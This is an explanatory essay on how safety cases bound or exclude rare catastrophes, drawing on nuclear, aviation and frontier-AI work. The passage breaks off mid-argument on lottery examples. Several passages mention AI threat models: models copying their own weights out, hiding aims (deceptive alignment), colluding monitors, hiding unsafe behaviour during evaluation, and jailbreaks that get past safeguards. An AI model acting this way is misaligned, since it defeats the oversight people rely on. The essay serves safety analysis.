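# Tail risks and far-fetched outcomes in safety case reasoning

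## What is a safety case, and where do unlikely catastrophes enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting the method to advanced AI systems. The writers of a safety case also have to address catastrophes that will almost certainly not happen. A reactor vessel could burst, or an AI system could help somebody build a weapon that kills millions, and the writers have to explain why it is acceptable to use the system anyway. They can argue that the probability is low enough, or that the outcome is too far-fetched to count. Both arguments describe the catastrophe as "unlikely", but they need different evidence.

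### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and illustrates each with an imaginary AI model.

The objective defines what "safe enough" means. In a hypothetical example, the developer must show that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks this objective into smaller claims that together imply it, for instance that the model lacks each of several capabilities it would need to do serious harm. Evidence supports the smaller claims and can include test results, expert judgement, and reports from red teams (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses). The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as which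 model is used, with which safeguards, by whom, and for how long. In the example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the developer must write a new case once later improvements exceed a stated allowance.

Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. All of them presume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. So, unlike with a checklist, a developer who has followed every rule must still explain why following those rules keeps people safe.

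### From reactors to AI models

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. A 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale, in the north of England, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Conditions that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to site licences still require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and periodic review of that case afterwards.

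Elsewhere, industries mostly adopted safety cases after an accident. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found that the spread of safety cases was closely tied to disasters. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people, and the public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Such changes reflected a shift in regulation from prescribing designs to setting goals and leaving operators to show that they had met them. The theory came later still, in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard made the explicit argument the core of the document and devised ways to draw it as a diagram.

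Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve, though they add that the same is true of most safety activities. Sujan and colleagues report the criticism that poor safety cases have contributed to accidents by turning safety into box-ticking.

The AI version comes largely from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies. Safety engineers have reservations. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature concentrates on the moment of deployment, when developers test a finished system and report that they found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes failed to crash. The objection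 matters particularly for rare catastrophes, because a final round of tests will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million uses, whereas a design decision may rule it out.

### Six steps from a deployment to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues model their procedure on the methods that engineers use to trace how a machine can fail. It has six steps:

1. Define the whole deployment. The developers describe all the AI models, other software and people involved, and the setting in which they will operate. "Give 1,000 test users access through a chat console" is one such setting.
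2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. The developers replace the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with threat models, that is, described paths by which the system could cause a given harm.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the models. Auditors could check this one by trying to break in.
4. Split the deployment into subsystems small enough to analyse. A subsystem might be one AI model together with the "watchdog" models that monitor its output.
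5. Assess each subsystem on its own. The developers look for ways in which it could reach an unacceptable outcome without help from the others, and argue that the probability is acceptably low.
6. Assess the subsystems together. Many AI systems might attack at the same moment, before anyone can respond, or pool their knowledge to develop a weapon that none could develop alone.

The assessment of single subsystems involves some arithmetic. If each of $n$ subsystems had the same independent probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one did so would be $1-(1-p)^n$. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because developers who catch a failed attempt will react to it. Suppose they shut everything down as soon as they catch one. A catastrophe then requires that some attempt succeeds before they catch any. Let an attempt succeed with probability $s$, let the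 developers catch it with probability $c$, and let it otherwise fail unnoticed. The chance that success comes first is

$$\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

With invented figures of 1% for success and 19% for detection, the formula gives 5%. The developers then multiply this by the probability that there is any competent attempt. The formula treats attempts as independent, but they are not, because an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the system a generous number of practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

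### A small claim tree

The tree below shows the step from "no catastrophe" to threat models, using examples from Clymer and colleagues. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever has them can run the model.

- The AI systems will not cause a catastrophe during the deployment.
  - All the weights stay on the company's servers.
    - Outsiders do not steal the weights without substantial help from the AI systems.
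    - The AI systems do not copy their own weights to an outside machine.
  - The AI systems do not develop weapons of mass destruction.

Each lower claim is specific enough to test. But the top claim follows only if the branches cover every way in which the systems could cause a catastrophe, and this tree includes no claim that they do. Feakins and colleagues draw a tree with almost the same top claim but two different branches, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and one for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. Their tree has no branch for theft of the weights. Both trees are only illustrations, so these gaps are not mistakes, but in each case someone had to choose which branches to include.

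### Where an unlikely outcome can drop out

An outcome can most easily drop out of a safety case because nobody lists it. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's complaint that safety arguments often omit important threat models and that reviewers may not notice the gap. They also concede that red teams will inevitably miss some lines of attack. The problem was milder in older industries. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers in those industries worked from fixed specifications and could reasonably aim to analyse every hazard, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Buhl and colleagues think it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario of a general-purpose system one by one. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write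 an opposing "risk case" to fill the gaps. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases.

An outcome may also be listed and then removed because somebody judges it not credible. A single adjective can be enough to exclude it. For example, one of the main arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe is an inability argument, on which the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting". This leaves out any catastrophe that needs an unrealistic setting, without anyone estimating its probability. The exclusion may be sound, but that depends on how the writers of the safety case decided which settings were realistic.

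An unlikely outcome can also stay on the tree with a low probability assigned to it. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% over the period of deployment as an example of an acceptable threshold for catastrophe. Evidence for probabilities that low is hard to find. They give the example of a brake cable that snaps so rarely that it never does so in testing, but will snap in some car once the manufacturer has sold enough of them. AI systems likewise receive far more inputs in use than in evaluation, so a system that passes every test could still have a rare and catastrophic failure later.

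The last possibility is a general argument that covers the outcome without naming it. If three separate models must all misbehave before anything terrible happens, the developers need not list every odd input that could make one of them misbehave. Such an argument is attractive because it covers failures that nobody has thought of. But it does not cover failures with a common cause, so Clymer and colleagues have to go back to listing these. The models may share training data and therefore mistakes, or one malicious prompt may disable them all. Nuclear engineers had the same problem. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) quotes the historian Thomas Wellock on the findings of WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of the 1970s. Most of the overall risk came from seemingly minor events, including small coolant leaks, human error and common-cause failures,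 rather than from the "design basis accident", the severe accident that a plant's designers prepare it to withstand. Showing that a plant could survive the design basis accident had therefore left much of the risk unaddressed.

### Probability, expected loss and tail risk

A probability in a safety case is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an outcome is within a stated period. The expected loss is the sum, over all the outcomes, of each one's probability times the size of its loss:

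$$E[L]=\sum_i p_i L_i.$$

A tail risk is a low-probability outcome with very large losses. It can dominate the expected loss while being almost invisible in experience.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety objective that allows a probability of just under one in ten million per year for events that kill 1,000 people or more. If every such event killed exactly 1,000 people, the expected loss would be at most 0.0001 deaths per year. But "1,000 or more" has no upper limit. If the event killed all eight billion people alive, the same probability would mean an expected loss of up to 800 deaths per year, eight million times as many. A system with either risk would meet the objective, and a reviewer who watched it for a decade would almost certainly see no such event.

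For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want lower thresholds for worse outcomes, as in civil aviation, where regulators grade risks by likelihood and severity together. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that ordinary hazards usually have a level of reliability past which the remaining risk is acceptable, but that existential risks, meaning those that could permanently cut short humanity's long-term potential, do not, because one failure is final. They ask developers to keep reducing the probability of such a failure by repeated factors of ten. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the severity of an existential catastrophe is in effect infinite, even a negligible chance of it outweighs every other risk in the assessment. They would fall back on the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop when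 the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Bounding an outcome and excluding it

The writers of a safety case can either bound a tail risk or exclude it. To bound it, they keep the outcome on the tree and argue that its probability is below some figure. To exclude it, they take the outcome off the tree on the grounds that it is far-fetched, meaning that the world would have to depart greatly from how things are or normally go, whatever the outcome's probability. A low probability alone does not justify exclusion, because an outcome can be merely improbable, meaning that it is rare but needs little or nothing unusual to bring it about.

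In practice, ruling out an outcome and bounding its probability are easy to confuse. Clymer and colleagues consider a small organisation of AI systems that keep one another in check, and find it intuitively unlikely that they would all suddenly defect unless each had been willing to all along. They add that correlated failures in larger arrangements of this kind would be "more surprising and demanding of an explanation". This judgement isn't based on a measured frequency. It looks more like the start of a case for ruling the outcome out than like a bound, yet it is part of an argument that explicitly aims to bring the risk below an acceptable level.

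What counts as a defeater, a reason to doubt the claim, depends on whether the claim is a bound or an exclusion. A reviewer can challenge a bound by questioning the data, the statistical model, or the assumption that failures are independent. These objections don't apply to an exclusion, which the reviewer has to challenge by asking whether the writers have correctly described the normal course of things. A single near miss may be enough to defeat an exclusion even if it shifts a bound only slightly.

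Whether developers bound an outcome or exclude it also affects the total risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues let developers attach a probability to each claim in the tree and combine these into an overall figure. A bounded outcome adds a small amount to that figure, while excluding an outcome treats its probability as zero. If developers exclude an outcome only because its probability looked small, they omit a risk they should have counted, and the total will not show the omission. A reviewer who reads "not credible" in a safety case should therefore ask for either a probability with evidence or an account of what would have to go so strangely wrong for the outcome to occur. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so an outcome with neither remains unresolved.

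## How can anyone show that a catastrophe is very improbable?

To show that a catastrophe is improbable enough, a developer needs a maximum acceptable probability and evidence that the real probability is below it. In older industries, a regulator usually sets the maximum. The evidence is harder to get, and for very small probabilities testing alone cannot provide it.

### Where one in a billion comes from

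The best-known target comes from commercial aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites this figure from an FAA circular, and the International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic behind it. The aim is for failures of aircraft systems to cause at most one accident in ten million flight hours, and a large aircraft is assumed to have about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per hour.

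European rules describe such a failure as "extremely improbable". According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), this means nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The numerical requirement is a little weaker than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

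A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency and is idle most of the time, so British engineers instead set a target for its probability of failure each time it is needed. The target was $10^{-7}$ per demand for the Sizewell B reactor and $10^{-9}$ for the proposed UK EPR reactor, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Yet in draft guidance from 1991, the British nuclear inspectorate told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would do better than $10^{-4}$. The remaining factor of a thousand or more had to come from separate equipment. For example, software that fails once in 10,000 demands and a simpler back-up that fails once in 1,000 would together reach $10^{-7}$, provided their failures were independent.

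Aircraft designers also rely on several parts being unlikely to fail together. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), they must assume that any single part may fail and make sure that the aircraft can still fly and land safely when it does. They must also assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. This is why aircraft have a second engine and a second hydraulic system. Ordinary parts wear out often enough for engineers to measure how likely each failure is. They can then multiply these probabilities to estimate how likely a combination is, without having to observe a one-in-a-billion event.

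Multiplying probabilities works less well for design mistakes, because every copy of a part contains the same mistake. All software failures come from design mistakes, because programs do not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the aviation target did not cover software faults.

### How much testing it would take

Suppose a system goes through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its probability of failing on each trial is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

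$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The same reasoning applies to a system that runs continuously. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $t$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and setting this to 5% gives $\lambda\approx3/t$. Establishing a rate of one in a billion per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. The table shows this calculation for the targets above and for one that Littlewood and Strigini mention for a processor in urban trains.

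| Target | Failure-free record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Software in a British nuclear safety system: $10^{-4}$ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Sizewell B protection system: $10^{-7}$ per demand | 30 million demands |
| UK EPR protection system: $10^{-9}$ per demand | 3 billion demands |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner: $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
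| Safety processor for urban trains: $10^{-12}$ per hour | 3 trillion hours, or about 340 million years |

"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above $3/n$ would produce a failure-free record this long less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below $3/n$, which is the probability that someone deciding whether to use the system would like to know.

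To answer that person's question, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which start from a belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence comes in. Take an observer who starts with no opinion at all and watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing. They derive the probability that it will run for at least another $t$ hours:

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, we can therefore be 50% confident that the next thousand will also be free of failure. The same confidence about the next billion hours requires observing a billion hours without failure.

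Running a million copies at once would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. Engineers know that some complex products are extremely reliable because many copies have long records, but they learn this only after release. Such a record is also useful only if the test conditions resemble those of use. This is hard to achieve for AI systems, because attackers will look for inputs that the testers missed and, as Navaie points out, an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 that other doubts then matter more. The simulation may be wrong, or the program that checks the answers may mark a failure as a success.

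### What prior evidence and redundancy can add

Few observers start with no opinion. Engineers know something about a system before they test it, and the full version of the Bayesian formula has room for that knowledge:

$$R(t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the prior belief. When $a=1$, $b$ works like a number of failure-free hours that the observer assumes before any testing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours must start with $b = 999{,}000$ to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Almost all the confidence then comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

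A developer might try to justify so large a credit by pointing to a good record with earlier products. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer had no view of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

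Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. This was less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that often cause failures are removed first, and those that remain may cause them very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, in which case a clean record before the repair is little evidence that the software is reliable after it.

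Redundancy looks more promising. If three programs each failed on one demand in a thousand, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together on one in a billion. Engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write programs for the same task. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that this is more reliable than using a single version, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of these and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on one in 10,000. AI developers who use several models to monitor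 one another face the same problem, as Clymer and colleagues recognised when they went back to listing common causes.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining all these kinds of evidence, and found that this would be better than using any one of them but still far short of the targets. They concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to demonstrate such extreme reliability for complex software before it went into use.

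That leaves engineers with two options. They can admit that they cannot demonstrate the number, and judge the software on other grounds. Aviation takes this approach. Its software standard prescribes good practice and sets no numerical limit for software errors, because no method of estimating them was trusted enough. Engineers can instead design the surrounding system so that it never depends on ultra-reliable software, which is the reasoning behind the British nuclear limit of $10^{-4}$.

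Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini stood by this message but denied having set a universal ceiling. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They also wanted people to give more attention to the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program contains no faults. If engineers can justify 99% confidence that a simple program has none, the chance that a fault ever causes a failure is at most 1%, no matter how long the program runs. A bound on the failure rate doesn't cap the lifetime risk in this way, because the chance of at least one failure grows with every hour of use. A claim of perfection resembles an exclusion in a safety case, except that the engineers state how likely they are to be wrong.

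### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a difficulty that would remain even if the evidence were much better. Suppose that experts put the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Their figure holds only if their argument is sound. To find the probability that the catastrophe occurs, one has to allow for the chance that they have made a mistake. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. Then

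$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid\neg A).$$

The experts have estimated only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. Suppose that the argument looks solid and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that a flaw would not make the catastrophe likely, so that its probability in that case is again one in a thousand. The total is

$$0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx1.001\times10^{-6},$$

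or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If they refined their calculation and brought the one in a billion down to one in a trillion, the total would hardly move.

Proving the catastrophe impossible would not help much either, because the first term would fall to zero but the second would stay the same. So the formula applies to outcomes that a safety case excludes as well as to those whose probability it bounds, because the reasons for calling an outcome far-fetched may be mistaken.

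If an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. A flaw in an estimate of 30% could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also argue that their formula doesn't forbid everything, even though no argument can wholly rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They say that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take experts' figures at face value, the estimate of one in a billion would still become about one in ten million.

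### The collider calculations

Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

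The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the physicists had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument did contain an error, because it overstated how strongly the Earth's survival counts as evidence of safety. Even in a universe where such disasters were common, anyone around to ask the question would live on a planet that had escaped them. Their corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the error had not hidden any danger. The case shows that an error in a critical safety argument can go unnoticed for years, and that the argument's conclusion may still be true.

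For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the fear was of black holes, Ord and colleagues reason backwards from an acceptable loss. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. Suppose that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the sake of the experiment. Then

$$P(X\mid\neg A)P(\neg A)\le\frac{1{,}000}{6.5\times10^9}\approx1.5\times10^{-7}.$$

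"Probing the Improbable" assumes that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the Large Hadron Collider's safety report has a serious flaw, which it regards as optimistic. For the risk to be acceptable, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below about 0.15%. The paper found no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

Much depends on the probability of catastrophe if the safety report is wrong, and they admit that nobody knows what it is. A physicist who thinks that colliders would be very unlikely to destroy the Earth even if nobody had ever written a safety report might put it at one in a million. The expected loss from a flaw would then be less than one life, well within the limit. The formula cannot be used to check that estimate. The physicist needs a reason for it other than the safety report, since the estimate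 applies to the case in which the report is wrong.

Adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments in a safety case are wrong. The collider's later safety analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, combined three arguments. They first argued that any black holes would decay almost immediately. If the black holes did not decay, known physics suggested that they would keep their electric charge, and the dangerous scenario requires them to lose it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues call this a good example of how to bound such risks, though the three arguments could still share a mistaken assumption about physics.

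### Putting a number on the doubt

One way to estimate $P(\neg A)$ is to count how often similar arguments turn out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues report that journals in one large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. They also cite an estimate from a statistical model that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best. Even this is probably too low, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an arithmetic mistake can kill, staff make an error in about 1–2% of the doses they administer. From this, Ord and colleagues take one in a thousand as a plausible chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. However, these rates come from hospitals and medical journals, and may be a poor guide to the work of a team that has spent months on a single safety case.

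They also recommend splitting the question. For an argument to be sound, the background theory ($T$) must be adequate, the model built on it ($M$) must be adequate, and the calculations ($C$) must be correct:

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C).$$

Each part of a safety argument has failed before. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 released 15 megatons, though its designers had predicted between 4 and 8. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reaction of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Reviewers who check only the arithmetic will miss this kind of mistake.

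In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much confidence a safety case deserves. They distinguish a claim from the confidence in it with the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty. The forecast is "sunny", and the confidence in it is 95%. A developer can likewise make a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", with little confidence, or a weaker claim with more confidence.

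Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a published template for arguing that an AI model cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. The conclusion depends on all seven parts of the fragment. To be 95% confident in it, one must be about 99.3% confident in each part, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7% also add up to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% for claims that involve judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Other structures might do better, such as one in which several different arguments support the same claim.

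Even 95% is low compared with the figures in Ord and colleagues' examples. If $P(\neg A)$ is the remaining 5%, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe. Reducing $P(\neg A)$ to one in a thousand would require about 99.99% confidence in each of the seven parts.

These calculations need a probability for each part, and human experts often disagree about what it should be. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy gave an estimate, saw a summary of the others' answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds, and the researchers then averaged the results. On the questions they selected from the forecasting site Metaculus, this procedure was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters.

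Next they asked the copies about eight possible defeaters. The copies thought seven were more likely than not to hold, with probabilities from 62% to 73%. These included that serious attacks would remain undisclosed and that developers would have reasons to avoid shutting a system down. The copies gave a probability of 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

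The estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the procedure, so they are reproducible, but they may not be accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among 50 independent experts.

### Looking for defeaters

The numbers may be the least useful result of this exercise. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible figures on confidence, but thought that trying improved the safety case because it made people look for what might be wrong. Developers are badly placed to do this because they want their system to pass, and may unknowingly choose tests that it is likely to pass.

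They favour a process like a court, in which the developers make the strongest honest argument they can for safety and other people try to break it. The developers first attack their own argument, for instance by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking for the most likely reason. Colleagues who had no part in writing it then attack it, followed by outsiders. After each round, the developers revise the safety case and record any doubt they cannot resolve. In one review of a missile defence system, outside challengers discovered that the system could launch by accident. One of them attributed the discovery partly to the challengers having no wish to see the system declared safe.

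Barrett and colleagues leave open how much confidence a developer should gain by answering a defeater. The answer might only restore the confidence that people had before anyone raised the doubt, or the argument might now deserve more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. A long list of answered defeaters might mean that the argument is now very strong, or that it was weak to begin with and still has undiscovered faults.

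AI adds a source of error that retraction rates do not capture. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers increasingly use AI to write the documents that support a safety decision. Such documents can be coherent even if nobody understands them. A coherent document used to be fair evidence that its writers had thought carefully about the matter, and a reviewer who still treats it that way will underestimate $P(\neg A)$. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a deployment should have to explain the argument, make predictions from it and say which parts they do not understand.

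### Should safety engineers use probabilities at all?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the goal of safety is to eliminate losses rather than to push their probability below some tolerable level. On their view, a safety claim asserts that no foreseen state of the system and its surroundings leads to a loss.

There are good reasons to distrust very low estimates of failure probability. Organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of individual parts, get a tiny result and stop worrying. But parts that all work as designed can still interact in ways that cause an accident. Parts can also change in ways that no one included in the calculation. On one Space Shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and control modules that should have agreed began to read the sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues follow the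 safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that such probabilities are unknowable. In her method, analysts map who and what controls each part of a system, including managers and regulators, and search the map for hazardous states. The best response to a hazard is to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise. Kroll and colleagues also distrust the British rule that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable", because it can make a risk look acceptable when the operator has merely found it expensive to remove.

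Navaie has a narrower objection. He accepts that safety claims need stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, but does not think a target such as one in a billion makes sense for aligning AI systems with human values. Aviation has accident statistics, well-defined ways to fail and conditions that change slowly, and alignment research has none of these.

Littlewood and Strigini had answered a similar view in 2011, when some engineers they respected wanted to improve practices without using probabilities. If two groups disagree about which practices make a system safer, they disagree about which would lead to fewer accidents, and it is hard to see how to settle that without talking about frequencies. Littlewood and Strigini think the method has worked even if the calculation shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a new system.

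The elimination view is also limited to foreseen states. A team may redesign a system until no foreseen state leads to the loss, without showing that it foresaw every state that matters. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the team has reduced $P(X\mid A)$ to zero but left $P(\neg A)$ unchanged. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that nobody can establish safety absolutely, and that a safety claim holds only relative to the analysts' assumptions and model. Someone still has to judge how likely those assumptions are to fail and whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

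Their advice about design still holds despite this reply, and aviation has long followed a similar approach. Under European rules, as Sassofia describes them, designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". The aircraft has to stay safe when the part fails, even if the manufacturer can show that it almost never does. The estimate of one in a billion is used afterwards, for the combinations of failures that the design cannot survive.

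## What makes an outcome far-fetched rather than merely improbable?

Most people will say they know last night's football score if they have read it in a newspaper. They are less willing to say they know their lottery ticket will lose, even though that belief may be less likely to be wrong. If the newspaper misprints one score in 100,000 and the odds against the ticket are 14 million to one, a misprint is 140 times as likely as a win.

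Turri and Friedman (2014), in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, found a similar pattern in five experiments on beliefs about lottery tickets. People tended to deny that ticket holders knew they had lost when the ticket holders had only the long odds to go on, but to accept that they knew when they had learned it from a news report. *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* disputes the denial, arguing that ticket holders do know that they will lose. The introduction to *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, warns that the public often does not share the intuitions that philosophers treat as obvious. Still, the experiments suggest that people consider more than probability when they decide which errors to take seriously.

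Collins (2018), in *Simple belief*, thinks that "unlikely" has two meanings. It can mean improbable or far-fetched, and a lottery win is only the first. Philosophers disagree about what far-fetchedness consists in, and three examples help to compare their accounts:

- **A winning ticket**, at odds of 14 million to one.
- **A misprint** in the newspaper, at one in 100,000.
- **A rare input** that sets off harmful behaviour in a deployed AI model. Clymer and colleagues imagine a user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and so obtains information about bioweapons. They also imagine a model that goes "haywire" on an apparently random input. Suppose that this happens once in 14 million conversations, so that it is exactly as probable as the winning ticket.

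### Low probability alone

People treat the newspaper misprint as more far-fetched than the winning ticket, even though the misprint is more probable. This conflicts with the simplest account, on which an outcome is far-fetched if its probability is below some threshold. That account would also make the winning ticket and the rare input equally far-fetched. Thresholds cause trouble for acceptance too, since a rule of accepting whatever is more than 99% probable would have us accept, of each person in a large lottery, that he will lose. Harman (1973), in *Thought*, credits this awkward consequence to Henry Kyburg.

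Collins has a stranger example in which the two meanings of "unlikely" lead to opposite conclusions. He considers it crazy to suppose that he is a brain in a vat, receiving false experiences from a computer. But he would refuse a bet that offered a minute chance of a penny if he is not one and eternal damnation if he is, so he must give the idea some tiny probability. Now imagine a lottery so large that his chance of winning is only a ninth of that. God telephones and tells him that either he has won or he is a brain in a vat. Let $W$ be the win and $V$ the vat. Ignoring the possibility that both are true, the probability of the win is now

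$$P(W\mid W\text{ or }V)=\frac{P(W)}{P(W)+P(V)}=\frac{1}{1+9}=0.1.$$

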